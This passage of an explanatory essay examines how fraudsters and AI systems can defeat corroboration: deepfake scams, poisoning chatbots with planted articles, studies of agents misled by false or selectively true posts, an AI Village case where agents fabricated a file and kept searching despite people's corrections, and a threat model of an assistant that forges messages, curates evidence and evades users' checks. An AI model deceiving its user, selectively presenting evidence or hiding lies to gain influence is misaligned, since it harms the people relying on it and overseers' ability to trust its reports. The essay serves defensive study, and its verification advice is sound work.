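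A fraud in Singapore in May 2026 followed nearly the same plan. A businessman received WhatsApp messages and emails in the name of the Secretary to the Cabinet and had to sign a confidentiality agreement, according to Shin Min Daily News' *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister’s Secretary using deepfake technology* (2026). He then joined a Zoom meeting with a fake prime minister and other fake officials. VegOut's *Inside the deepfake Zoom “boardroom” that cost a Singapore businessman S$4.9 million* says that a supposed lawyer later told him where to send the money, and that the fraud ended when he contacted the real Secretary. The police later obtained footage of the meeting, in which all the sound, including the voices of the different officials, came through a single account.

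In all three frauds, the fraudsters demanded secrecy, which explains how controlling a few channels could be enough. Each victim had many other channels, including colleagues at the next desk, but the fraudsters didn't have to control those if the victim agreed not to use them. The fraudsters used AI to produce the faces and voices, but they didn't need it to get the victims to agree to secrecy.

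### The wristband that didn't exist

Fraudsters can also fake agreement between sources to influence AI systems. On 15 March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV exposed firms that sell *generative engine optimisation*, or techniques for getting products into chatbots' answers, on its annual consumer-rights programme. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) quotes the manager of one firm, who said the key was to build "a sufficient evidence chain". He said that when an AI model compares several sources and finds that they favour a client, it will put that client first.

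To demonstrate the method, an industry insider invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, with features that included "quantum entanglement sensing" (China Media Project, 2026). A program he had bought on a shopping site wrote more than a dozen articles about the wristband and posted two of them. Two hours later, he asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9, and it repeated the articles' claims. Over the next three days he published 11 more articles, posing as expert reviewers, compilers of industry rankings and satisfied customers. He then asked for a good health wristband without naming one, and two AI models listed the Apollo-9 prominently.

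The second result is more worrying, because a dozen or so articles were enough to compete with the many reviews of real wristbands. In the first, nobody else had written about the Apollo-9, so a chatbot that searched for the name found only the insider's articles. A person who searches for a fresh false story may likewise find only copies of it.

A television demonstration does not show how often chatbots fail, however, and the companies disputed how widely it applied. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected, and that Alibaba said the same of the core reasoning of its model Qwen. Alibaba's answer does not address the problem, because a model can reason correctly from articles that are all false. Chatbots now describe the Apollo-9 as a fake, but aritang, a blogger who summarised the broadcast, attributes this to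 the news coverage, which gave them other material to find. The blogger also reports that, the day after the programme, someone repeated the trick with a different invented product.

Sometimes a single web page is enough to get AI systems to repeat a false claim. In February 2026 a journalist announced on his own website that he had won a hot-dog eating championship that didn't exist. Within about a day, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim, according to Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026).

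### One false article placed first

Hardly anyone had written about hot-dog-eating journalists, so the chatbots had nothing to compare the page with. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested what happens when the truth is easy to find. They generated four imaginary internets, containing 15,476 articles on 77 websites in total, and wrote questions about the events in them. They discarded any question that GPT-5 could usually answer without searching, which left 587.

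Six *AI agents*, language models that can take actions such as searching and opening pages, received the questions. Each could search and read for up to 100 rounds. In half the trials, the top result of the agent's first search was a false article written for that question. Several true articles contradicted it, and usually nothing else supported it.

| Who answered | Correct without the false article | Correct with the false article first |
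|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People | 98% | 93% |

GPT-5 gave nearly three-quarters fewer correct answers when one false article was present. The two smallest models did badly with or without the article. GPT-5 searched or opened a page 6.5 times per question without the false article and 6.6 times with it, so the contradiction hardly made it look further. The models also reported high confidence in their wrong answers.

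In the wristband case, the false articles agreed with one another. The models' mistake here was mainly that they accepted a single false article without corroboration. The true articles agreed with one another, so an agent that had looked for a second source would usually have found one that contradicted the false article.

Shah and Ozgur tested only a small sample of people, on questions from one of the four worlds, to show that the questions were answerable. Still, the gap is too wide to be explained by impossible questions. The models' age is a bigger limitation. The newest was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. All six also worked from one plain prompt, without the extra checks a commercial product might have. The percentages therefore don't measure current systems.

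### True posts, unsupported conclusion

An agent could guard against such an article by checking each item it reads. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, built an attack that would pass this check because every item is true.

The study started with 1,090 rumours from six news events on Twitter. For each rumour, one AI agent gathered true material that seemed to point towards it, a second arranged the material into a series of posts, and a third checked the facts and asked for revisions. Separate accounts then published the posts, none of which stated the rumour as fact. In one case, the posts placed a police officer near the start of the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and later reported his death. The agent reading them concluded that he had been the first victim, which no post had said.

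Hu and colleagues tested 14 models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and 12 of them accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time. On the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, the full procedure succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 27% for a single agent with one prompt. Masterman's double agents, too, did best when they left the conclusion to the Germans. A second source can't help much against this method, because it would confirm that the officer was there and that he died, while the mistake lies in the inference connecting those facts.

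The study counts accepting a rumour as an error because no single post established the claim. But a rumour is a claim that people pass on before anyone has verified it, and some rumours are true, so these figures don't measure how often the models accepted something false. The test is a fair way to check whether a model goes beyond its evidence, but it is stricter than counting only the false claims a model accepted.

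*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study, reported that models with stronger reasoning were easier to mislead. The later paper's test of step-by-step reasoning is consistent with this but covers only two small models, so the question remains open.

Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that checks whether any single post would establish the claim. It raised an alarm on 91% of the misleading feeds and 4% of ordinary ones from the same events, and agents shown its results made better decisions. But when the team arranged posts in the same suggestive way around claims that were not rumours, the monitor found direct support in only 39% of the feeds. It would therefore cast doubt on many sound conclusions, including any that follow only from two posts together.

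### Beliefs that outlast the fabricator

Agents increasingly read what other agents have written, so one agent can treat another's mistake as evidence. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, using groups of six agents. Only one agent in each group, the fabricator, was instructed to promote a false claim, such as the existence of an invented product.

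In each of ten rounds, every agent searched a small simulated web, read messages from its neighbours, reported whether it accepted the claim, and updated a private memory. The fabricator published a new article each round, and so did any other agent that accepted the claim. If all five other agents accepted it in the first round, the web would hold 25 supporting articles after four rounds, including the one the fabricator published at the start, and 20 of them would come from agents that had no instructions to deceive. A newcomer would see six authors in agreement, although the fabricator was the only source of the claim.

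Yu and colleagues tried 540 false claims on ten models. The table gives five of them, with results averaged over three patterns of communication.

| Model | Accepted the claim when asked alone | Accepted it after ten rounds in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |

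GPT-5.5 and the two Claude models are newer than any model in the Synthetic Web test. They resisted the claims better than the other models here, but still accepted between a third and a half of them. So, at least on this test, the weakness was smaller in newer models but still present.

The test was hard in that no source denied that the invented thing existed, because the background pages the simulated web began with never mentioned it. The agents could have answered "uncertain", which was the right response to several articles of unknown origin. But a person who read several articles about an unfamiliar gadget might also assume it was real, and the study has no human results for comparison.

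When Yu and colleagues silenced the fabricator after the fifth round but left its articles in place, acceptance five rounds later had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. They tested this only on two small models. The fabricator's old articles and the agents' memories could have been enough to keep acceptance high. The agents' own articles may not be the main reason, since acceptance also stayed high in a version where only the fabricator could publish.

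A reminder to think independently cut acceptance only from 84% to 80%. Adding articles after the claim had spread to refute it cut acceptance to 57%, and sending every agent a correction cut it to 28%. Corrections that named the claim worked much better than general warnings, as the hint about intermediaries did for Enke and Zimmermann's participants. But someone has to know which claim is false before they can correct it.

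### An empty file

Yu and colleagues told one agent to lie. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a false record that appeared without any such instruction in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a set of files.

In mid-2025 four AI agents were organising an event. One of them, running on OpenAI's o3, referred to a contact list of 93 people that didn't exist. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file in the shared folder with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. Agents that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox. Over four days, each of the four agents spent more than eight hours on the search, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. The search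 ended only when a person stepped in.

The number 93 in the file name came from o3's request, and nobody had counted any contacts. The file only repeated o3's message, but it seemed to corroborate the message because it was a different kind of evidence, from a different agent, with the same number in it.

Nothing in this account suggests that either agent intended to mislead the others. Language models often produce plausible but false details, and creating a file with the expected name is a clumsy way of complying with a request. Without that intent, o3 doesn't count as a fabricator. Hu and colleagues mention a similar mistake in a cybersecurity evaluation reported by Anthropic. A Claude agent mistook a real company for part of an authorised exercise because the company's name resembled the fictional target's and its systems were reachable from the exercise network. If the agent had logged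 the company as a permitted target, it would have recorded something false without lying.

Neither agent hid where the file had come from, so a record of who made it, and on what evidence, would have led back to o3's message. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping such records. But a deliberate fabricator would falsify them too, and would change the story when someone expressed doubt, as the British did after reading German messages. A single false record can't show whether it came from a mistake or from deliberate fabrication. A pattern of false records that served some purpose and changed with the risk of discovery would be better evidence of intent.

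### Is a second model an independent check?

When someone checks one model's answer by asking another, how much the second answer adds depends on whether the two models tend to make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and others of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If two models chose at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would match only a third of the time.

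The 60% figure leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, so the check may be better than it sounds. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and the second agrees with the first.

| How the models' errors are related | Second agrees if the first is right | Second agrees if the first is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance the shared answer is right |
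|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 80% | 7% | 12 | 98% |
| Same wrong answer in 60% of shared errors | 80% | 12% | 6.7 | 96% |
| As above, and the second errs on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong | 90% | 36% | 2.5 | 91% |
| Both repeat the same web page | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |

In this example, matching wrong answers do fairly little harm if the models usually err on different questions, and more harm if both err on the same ones. So a second model can still be worth consulting about ordinary errors, although its agreement deserves less weight than that of an unrelated source.

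If someone has tampered with the evidence, models may share an error that has nothing to do with how their makers trained them. Hu and colleagues built their misleading feeds with a single model, GPT-4.1-mini, and the feeds misled models from all four families. They also tested whether a group of agents would catch the mistake. Five separate runs of a model read the same posts and voted, and the majority still accepted the rumour in 60% to 75% of cases, depending on the group of models. An additional model that could read the posts and all five reports accepted it in 58% to 70%. The five votes resemble Wittgenstein's several copies of the morning paper, because every run read the same posts, as did the additional model.

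A second model may also agree because it has seen the first model's answer. Reid and colleagues describe evidence that language models tend to move towards the apparent consensus of other agents, and they suggest hiding earlier answers until each model has given its own. This prevents two models from copying each other, but a false document that both have read can still mislead them. Reid and colleagues also recommend using models from different companies, but note that the AI Village already had such a mix. Its agents still searched for the list for four days because they all had access to the same file.

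## Could an AI with broad access to a person's information defeat corroboration?

Suppose the fabricator is the clerk's own AI assistant, which sorts the mail, runs the searches, summarises the documents and places the calls, instead of a thief with a stolen password and two phones. The assistant would mediate most of the clerk's *information environment*, meaning all the channels through which a person learns about the world. It could forge an email from the supplier, leave out the real supplier's denial and falsely claim to have phoned to check.

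*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar hypothetical case in government. A politician's AI assistant wants her to distrust a longtime adviser and tells her that he is undermining her. Her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. The AI fabricates a think tank report purporting to show that his advice has been poor. She receives messages about an issue he told her to ignore, some of them from constituents who don't exist. When she asks for evidence on his side, the assistant shows her the weakest it can find. By the time she has to decide, six sources support the claim, and all of them lead back in some way to the same AI.

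### Five premises

The argument that an AI could defeat corroboration in this way has five premises:

1. The AI handles most of the person's channels.
2. It can keep a false story consistent across them.
3. It sees the person's doubts as they form.
4. It can answer the person's attempts to check, or divert them.
5. It has an aim that deception serves.

If all five premises hold, agreement among the person's sources is almost worthless as evidence. The premises are linked, because an assistant that reads and sends someone's messages will also see many of their doubts and receive many of their attempts to check. Most of the argument therefore depends on what the assistant can access and what it aims to do.

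### How much access do people give?

If a user connects their mailbox, calendar and files, a commercial assistant can search them, summarise what it finds and draft replies. Most people in the United States don't seem to have given an assistant this access. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 people, 30% had used AI to summarise text and 20% to write an email, while 52% wouldn't consider letting it write one. In a poll by QuestionPro, which sells survey software, about a quarter of respondents would let AI manage their calendar, 19% would let it pay bills, and 61% would refuse to let it handle bills at all.

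Looking things up is more common. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 42% of US adults use chatbots to search for information, 38% of employed adults use them for work, and 13% get news from them. But use is often light. In Ipsos' *National AI Usage Survey* (2026), 16% of 1,032 AI users had used an AI service nearly every day in the previous week, and 34% had used one on only one day. The Reuters Institute found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but only 1% of people called AI their main source.

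These surveys mostly count how often people choose to use a chatbot. Other AI systems rank social media posts and summarise search results without being asked, so AI filters more of what people see than the surveys measure. However, the argument requires one AI, or several acting together, to handle most of a person's channels. Different companies run the feed, the search engine and the mailbox, and for most private people the first premise is still false.

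The assumption that an AI has broad access to a person's information is more realistic at work. Reid and colleagues report that organisations already use AI agents to process documents, answer customers and search internal records. An employee whose firm has adopted such a system may have little say in which channels pass through it.

### Consistency, doubts and checks

MI5 needed a weekly committee and a large staff to keep its agents' stories straight. Software makes the stories easy to write, but current AI agents aren't reliably consistent. Reid and colleagues describe them as prone to making up answers, misstating how confident they are and losing track of long tasks. Losing track could make it hard for them to maintain a lie for months.

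An assistant has some advantages over MI5, though. It can keep notes on what it has said, and because it reads the incoming mail, it knows much of what other people have told its user. But it can't know what a neighbour told the user in person, however good its memory is.

People reveal their doubts to chatbots by asking questions. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they ask follow-up questions, the most common use. The British had to intercept and decipher messages to learn which stories the Germans doubted, whereas an assistant receives the question directly. But people don't type all their doubts. They may mention them over dinner, or feel uneasy and wait.

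Recent frauds show that software can already imitate a colleague on a video call, so an AI could answer some checks by posing as the person contacted. It could answer others as itself, because some people ask a chatbot whether a source is reliable. But people don't accept everything a chatbot tells them. Chatbot users who click through to a news source are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify the story. In QuestionPro's poll, 36% said they would trust their own judgement if an AI recommendation conflicted with it, and 9% said they would trust the AI.

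### Where would the aim come from?

The AI's aim could come from a person. A fraudster might take over an assistant, or its maker might want to steer users towards a product. A foreign state might also tamper with a model's training to give it a secret loyalty, a case discussed in the LessWrong post. The AI can have an aim in the relevant sense without having wishes of its own, as long as its actions keep pushing towards a particular outcome. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, models told to promote a false claim did so.

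An AI might also acquire the aim in training. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argued that a system with long-term objectives of its own would have a reason to behave well and appear trustworthy during tests, whether or not it was, because developers would then deploy it and give it more influence. The argument doesn't show that training will produce such objectives, and there is much less evidence that an AI would deceive its user for months for its own purposes than that it would do so on instruction. But the victim's sources would be equally worthless in both cases.

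### Four powers

An AI can weaken corroboration without complete control. The table lists four powers it could have, from the easiest to obtain to the hardest.

| Power | Effect on corroboration | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing false content | Adds sources that agree with the lie | Find true reports that contradict it |
| Choosing what the person sees | Removes the true reports | Ask somebody directly |
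| Answering as someone else | Makes the direct question another controlled channel | Make a check the AI doesn't expect |
| Knowing which check comes next | Lets the AI prepare an answer, or postpone the lie | Make a check the AI can neither answer nor foresee |

Anyone with the right software can write false content without access to the victim's accounts. To choose what the victim sees, an AI has to sit between the victim and the sources, as a search engine or spam filter does. It can answer as someone the victim tries to reach only if it controls the victim's outgoing calls or messages, or the contact details the victim uses. To predict the victim's next check, it also has to observe their habits over time.

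An assistant can mislead someone without saying anything false by choosing what they see. Suppose the politician's adviser has made 30 good recommendations and 10 bad ones. The politician asks to see ten examples, and the assistant shows her eight bad ones and two good ones. All ten are real, so looking them up would only confirm them.

Suppose also that a good adviser is right 75% of the time and a poor one 25%. Each failure is then three times as probable from a poor adviser, and each success three times as probable from a good one. If the ten were a random sample, six more failures than successes would favour "poor" by 3⁶, or 729 to 1. But an assistant choosing examples to discredit him could have found eight failures and two successes in either kind of adviser's record, so its selection has a likelihood ratio of 1. The full record has 20 more successes than failures, which favours "good"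 by 3²⁰, or more than three billion to one.

Hu and colleagues misled AI models with true posts in much the same way. The LessWrong post suggests that AI persuasion may often work by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest, though it says that it does not strongly support this claim. If the claim is right, a rule against assistants saying anything false would not protect the politician. She would need to get the full list of recommendations from another source.

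### How often would a check escape?

Suppose that a fifth of a person's channels lie outside the AI's control and that the person checks a claim through three channels chosen at random. Each check has an 80% chance of landing on a controlled channel. The chance that all three do is 0.8³, or 51%, so at least one check escapes with a probability of 49%. If *u* is the share of channels outside the AI's control and *k* is the number of checks, the general formula is

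$$1-(1-u)^k$$

With ten random checks, the probability rises to 89%.

People rarely choose at random how to check a claim. They tend to use whatever is most convenient, such as a search box or a reply button, and an assistant is likely to handle those channels. If each check has only a one in twenty chance of using a channel outside the assistant's control, the chance that at least one of three checks does so falls to 14%. If people ask the assistant to do the checking, it falls to zero.

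A check through a channel the AI doesn't control can also fail to reveal the lie. The person's friend may not know the answer, or may repeat what her own assistant told her. The last column of the table assumes that half of the uncontrolled channels would reveal the lie.

| How the person makes three checks | Chance that at least one escapes | Chance that at least one reveals the lie |
|---|---|---|
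| At random | 49% | 27% |
| By convenience | 14% | 7% |
| The assistant makes two, and the person makes one at random | 20% | 10% |
| The assistant makes all three | 0% | 0% |
| Two at random, and one by meeting someone in person | 100% | 60% |

Meeting someone helps so much because it guarantees the user one check outside the AI's control, but only if the user chose whom to meet. If the AI suggested the expert and arranged the appointment, the expert may be an accomplice or someone the AI has already misled.

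These figures assume that the AI tells the lie regardless of which checks the person is likely to make. An AI that could predict those checks might lie only when it expected none to escape. Suppose its predictions are right 90% of the time, both when a check would escape and when none would. It would then lie in about half of all cases, and a check would escape in only 10% of those, compared with 49% before. A patient fabricator might accept giving up the other half of its opportunities.

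### Why the deception might fail

Even if an AI controlled everything one person read, people could still discover the deception by talking to one another. The politician's adviser can walk into her office and ask why she has stopped returning his calls. Her chief of staff can ask the think tank about its report. To prevent this, the AI would have to mislead everyone she might talk to or keep her from talking to them, and each extra person it misled would have colleagues and relatives too. The fraudsters who imitated chief executives demanded secrecy for the same reason.

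Physical events can also expose a lie about goods, money or people's movements, because the AI can't make those events match the lie by writing messages. If the clerk pays a thief, the real supplier doesn't get its money. The assistant could hide the supplier's reminders for a while, and even answer them with excuses, but sooner or later the supplier's driver will refuse to unload.

Contradictions therefore accumulate. Suppose the AI tells the clerk ten lies and the clerk makes three random checks on each. If the checks are independent and each has a 10% chance of revealing a lie, the chance that at least one of the 30 does so is 96%. If the clerk chooses checks by convenience instead, the chance is still 53%. An AI that means to deceive someone for years has to survive far more checks than one that needs a single payment.

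When one assistant controls every channel, a single discovered fabrication could discredit them all. When a double agent aroused suspicion, the British could hope that the Germans would still trust the others. But if the clerk finds that the assistant altered a letter from the bank, every email, search result and call it handled comes under suspicion too. If the assistant has millions of users, any of them might catch it and warn the rest.

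How much one contradiction proves depends on how often honest assistants make mistakes. Suppose the clerk initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the assistant is deceptive, and that a deceptive assistant would misreport a letter like this half the time. If an honest one would do so once in 1,000 times, the discovery raises the chance of deception to 83%. If an honest one would do so once in 20 times, the chance rises only to 9%. The LessWrong post says people may well dismiss such a discovery as an ordinary AI mistake. Ordinary mistakes therefore make a deceptive AI somewhat harder to identify, and a contradiction would be stronger evidence of deception if assistants were more reliable. But people would also trust more reliable assistants more, and probably give them more access.

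The simplest obstacle is that people can refuse access. According to Pew Research Center, most US adults expect AI to put their personal information at risk. EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns* reports a survey in which 31% of US adults said they would drop a product if they couldn't turn off its AI assistant. Carlsmith compares limiting an AI's access to hiring a contractor without giving him access to the company's bank account. He adds that this works less well if the contractor is good at hacking.

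The post replies that if AI advice is usually excellent, a politician who double-checks it will act more slowly than rivals who don't, and she may lose to them. This is a serious objection to any plan that relies on constant vigilance. It has less force against checking only a few decisions where a mistake would do serious damage, because a day's delay in dismissing an adviser, for example, seldom matters.

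Together, these obstacles make it much harder to sustain a long deception about things many people can observe than to lie once to one person. A single lie about what an absent colleague said in private would meet few of them if the person hearing it had to act the same day.

### Pessimists and sceptics

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists social manipulation among the "superpowers" that might help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage people to do what it wants. Bostrom defines these powers relative to other agents, so an AI that manipulates people brilliantly may lack this superpower if other AIs are equally capable and willing to expose it.

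*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that people's defences against manipulation developed in response to other people, so a superintelligent AI might find very different methods that they are not prepared for. It might also need only to nudge someone already wavering between two choices, which would be hard to notice.

Carlsmith is more cautious than either. He warns against assuming that being better than humans at something makes an AI capable of anything, and he expects people to have much better monitoring by the time such systems exist, some of it run by other AIs. He thinks people might well catch and correct AIs that seek power. His main worry is that, after early failures, training that punishes an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that would get caught. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which lies those are, so the number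 of known incidents could fall while the problem remained.

If an AI's early deceptions are clumsy and people catch them, people will learn to limit its access to their information. But if developers train away only the visible lies, the next generation may look honest only because its remaining lies are harder to detect.

The best-known sceptics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, quotes them at length. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", to be dealt with during development and after release. They expect organisations to test a system on less important work before trusting it with consequential decisions, and they think adoption will be slow. About 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5%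 to 3.5% of working hours.

According to the reply, which gives no figures, armed forces already use AI and many people let it answer their messages unsupervised. These examples show that some people grant access before the problem is solved, but the surveys show that most still don't. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about gradual testing applies well to a system that misunderstands instructions, because its mistakes will show up in minor tasks too. It applies less well to the kind Carlsmith describes, which would do minor tasks honestly because it expected more responsibility later. So the disagreement is partly about whether such systems will exist and partly about whether engineers would notice if they did.

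Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. False stories were already plentiful, they said, but had limited spread because most people mainly follow established news outlets and have little appetite for anything else. Falsehoods that were easier to produce, better written or more personal would therefore change little. This is a good reason to doubt that writing false content is enough to deceive the public. But it doesn't cover an assistant that summarises those established outlets, because a reader who follows them through the assistant would be relying on a channel the fabricator controls.

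Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, and people have begun to test this. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, describes a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than people at leading others to both right and wrong answers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than expert human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, says the experiments covered donations to charity as well as opinions on policy.

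These results count against the prediction's claim about trained humans, but less clearly against its claim about self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier test in which people donated a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. Their critic also cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. Those cases are serious, but they don't show whether a trained person would have been more or less persuasive than the chatbot.

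An AI may not need great persuasive skill. In the comments on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a sceptic compares AIs to technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases. The sceptic says that politicians trust these advisers too much or too little, yet democracies survive. The post's author replies that human advisers could rarely influence many decision-makers at once, and that politicians still judged for themselves whether the advisers were right. An AI that summarises a politician's documents and conversations would do part of that judging for her.

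The sceptic accepts that people would be strongly tempted to defer to AIs as capable as the author imagines, but calls this a problem of competence, not persuasion. The author had already conceded much of this by arguing that an AI could rely on earned trust and control of information, as the double agents did. Experiments on persuasive conversation therefore test only part of the danger.

### A person, a firm and a government

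How many channels an AI would have to control, and who might contradict it, depends on the target.

| Target | What would help the AI | What would help the target |
|---|---|---|
| Private person | One assistant may handle most channels, and nobody has a duty to check | Family, friends and everyday physical life |
| Firm | Many employees may rely on the same system and the same files | Banks, suppliers, customers and auditors with their own records |
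| Government | Secrecy limits who can compare notes, and a few people make the decisions | Rival agencies, opposition parties, courts and journalists |

A private person is probably the easiest to deceive about a single matter. Someone who lives alone and manages their money, appointments and correspondence through one assistant could come close to meeting the first four premises. But most people share their lives with others who would notice if something important was wrong.

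A firm has more people, but that helps only if they get their information through different channels. If the same agent system prepares the figures for the sales, finance and legal departments, the departments' agreement is worth little more than one report. But a firm's claims about money usually have a matching record somewhere else, and it has some employees whose job is to compare the two. A second department can also stop a payment, as the back office did at the New York investment bank.

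The LessWrong post uses governments as its example because a false belief there could do the most harm and because they are adopting AI quickly. They also have the most sources and the most opponents eager to prove them wrong. In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network, and that the department would make all appropriate data from its military systems available to AI. Using models from two companies would add little protection against a falsehood in data that both models read.

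Another commenter on the post describes how British police barred Israeli football fans from a match partly on evidence that an AI system had invented, including a record of an earlier visit to Britain by the team. The false record got past the police and influenced their decision, apparently without anyone intending it. A football match has thousands of witnesses and leaves records all over the country, so people outside the police could tell that the team's earlier match hadn't happened, and the local police chief resigned. Outsiders would have found it much harder to disprove an invented remark in a confidential meeting.

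## Which checks can stay outside a fabricator's control?

People could disprove the invented football match because they had learned about real matches from sources other than the police's AI system. A person can prepare a similar advantage by keeping an *out-of-band check*, which verifies a claim through a different route from the one that delivered it.

The clerk needs a separate route that the clerk chooses and already had before the deception began. Separate routes alone aren't enough, because one thief could have been behind the email, text message and phone call that the clerk received. A thief who chooses the route will pick a channel the thief controls, as Wasendorf did with his post office box. Anyone who searches for the supplier's number after the email arrives may find a page that the thief published for that purpose.

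The clerk can't be sure when a deception began, so older records are safer. A phone number on the original signed contract is better than one added to the contact list last month. If the supplier was a sham from the start, none of its contact details will help, and the clerk has to ask someone with separate knowledge of it, such as another customer.

### Calling back

In a *call-back*, the checker ends the conversation and phones the person on a number already on file. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026) surveyed 465 corporate finance staff, and 94% said their organisations verify transfer requests this way. But staff don't always use the number on file. At one organisation in the survey, someone posing as a client emailed new bank details, and the accounts team confirmed them by calling the number in that email. The organisation lost nothing, because its system failed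 to update the details and the thief's account later turned out not to accept wire transfers.

The value of a call-back depends mainly on who answers. Let *a* be the chance that the real supplier confirms a genuine change, *w* the chance that the thief answers for the number when the change is false, and *b* the chance that the real supplier carelessly confirms a false change. The likelihood ratio of a confirmation is then

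$$\frac{a}{w+(1-w)\,b}$$

The table assumes that *a* is 95% and that the clerk starts by giving the change a 10% chance of being genuine.

| How the clerk checks | Thief answers (*w*) | Careless yes (*b*) | Ratio | Probability after a confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the number in the email | 100% | 0% | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| Calls the number on file and reads out the new account number | 1% | 5% | 16 | 64% |
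| Calls the number on file and asks the supplier for the account number | 1% | 0% | 95 | 91% |

The check in the last row is better than the one in the second because a busy employee may confirm a number without looking it up, but is very unlikely to produce the thief's account number by accident. C. I. Lewis made this point about witnesses who independently tell the same story.

A call-back takes a few minutes, or a day if nobody answers. It fails if the thief has changed the number on file, perhaps by sending a harmless-looking notice of a new phone number a month earlier. A change of contact details therefore needs the same check as a change of bank details. The firm's rule also doesn't stop a thief who calls the bank posing as the firm, so the bank needs its own way to check who is calling.

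### Cloned voices and secret words

Official advice in the United States now treats a familiar voice as weak evidence. The FBI Internet Crime Complaint Center's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) warns about fraudsters who imitate senior officials with AI-generated voices. It advises people to find a number for the person independently and call it, and, if a known contact writes from a new number or app, to confirm the change through a route they have already confirmed. NASA Federal Credit Union's *That Voice on the Phone May Not Be Who You Think* (2026) suggests that someone who can't reach a relative after an alarming call should try another relative who can find out what is happening.

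The FBI also lists flaws to look and listen for, such as distorted hands and a lag in the voice, but concedes that AI-generated content is often hard to identify. Checking for these flaws will become less useful as the software improves. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the artificial parts of recordings, and the participants did worse than chance on speech that was entirely synthetic. The voices belonged to strangers, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would detect a copy of their own daughter's voice.

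The FBI and a researcher quoted in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) recommend that families agree on a secret word. The word shows that the caller knows something an impostor shouldn't. It takes almost no effort to set up, but it works only if the family agreed on it in person and never put it in a message, because an assistant that reads their messages or transcribes their calls could learn it. The person who receives the call should ask for the word and never say it first, or an impostor could collect it from one relative and use it on another.

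People also forget secret words, especially when they are frightened. SOE's agents were supposed to include a similar sign in their radio messages, and staff in London explained away its absence for more than a year. A family should decide in advance what to do when the word is missing, and the simplest rule is to hang up and call back. Only 42% of organisations in AFP's survey used passcodes known only to the two parties to a transfer.

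### Meeting in person and asking a colleague

Face-to-face contact removes the phone and the screen from the check. In AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes* (2026), a bank executive tells of a person who received an urgent email from the boss asking for an immediate payment, while the boss was sitting in the next chair. (BEC stands for business email compromise, which is fraud through imitated or hijacked email accounts.)

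Few suppliers are close enough to meet easily, so a meeting is usually worth the trouble only for colleagues or very large sums. MOREnet's *Verify Before Trust*, a guide for financial staff, gives in-person verification as one way to check changes to employees' own bank details. This works only if the checker can recognise the other person, and that person is honest and hasn't also been deceived.

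Having a second member of staff review a payment can also help, but only if that person looks at something new. In another case from AFP's survey, a thief took over a supplier's mailbox and sent false invoices, which went through "with all approval steps". If every approver examines the same invoice, the extra approvals add little independent evidence that it is genuine.

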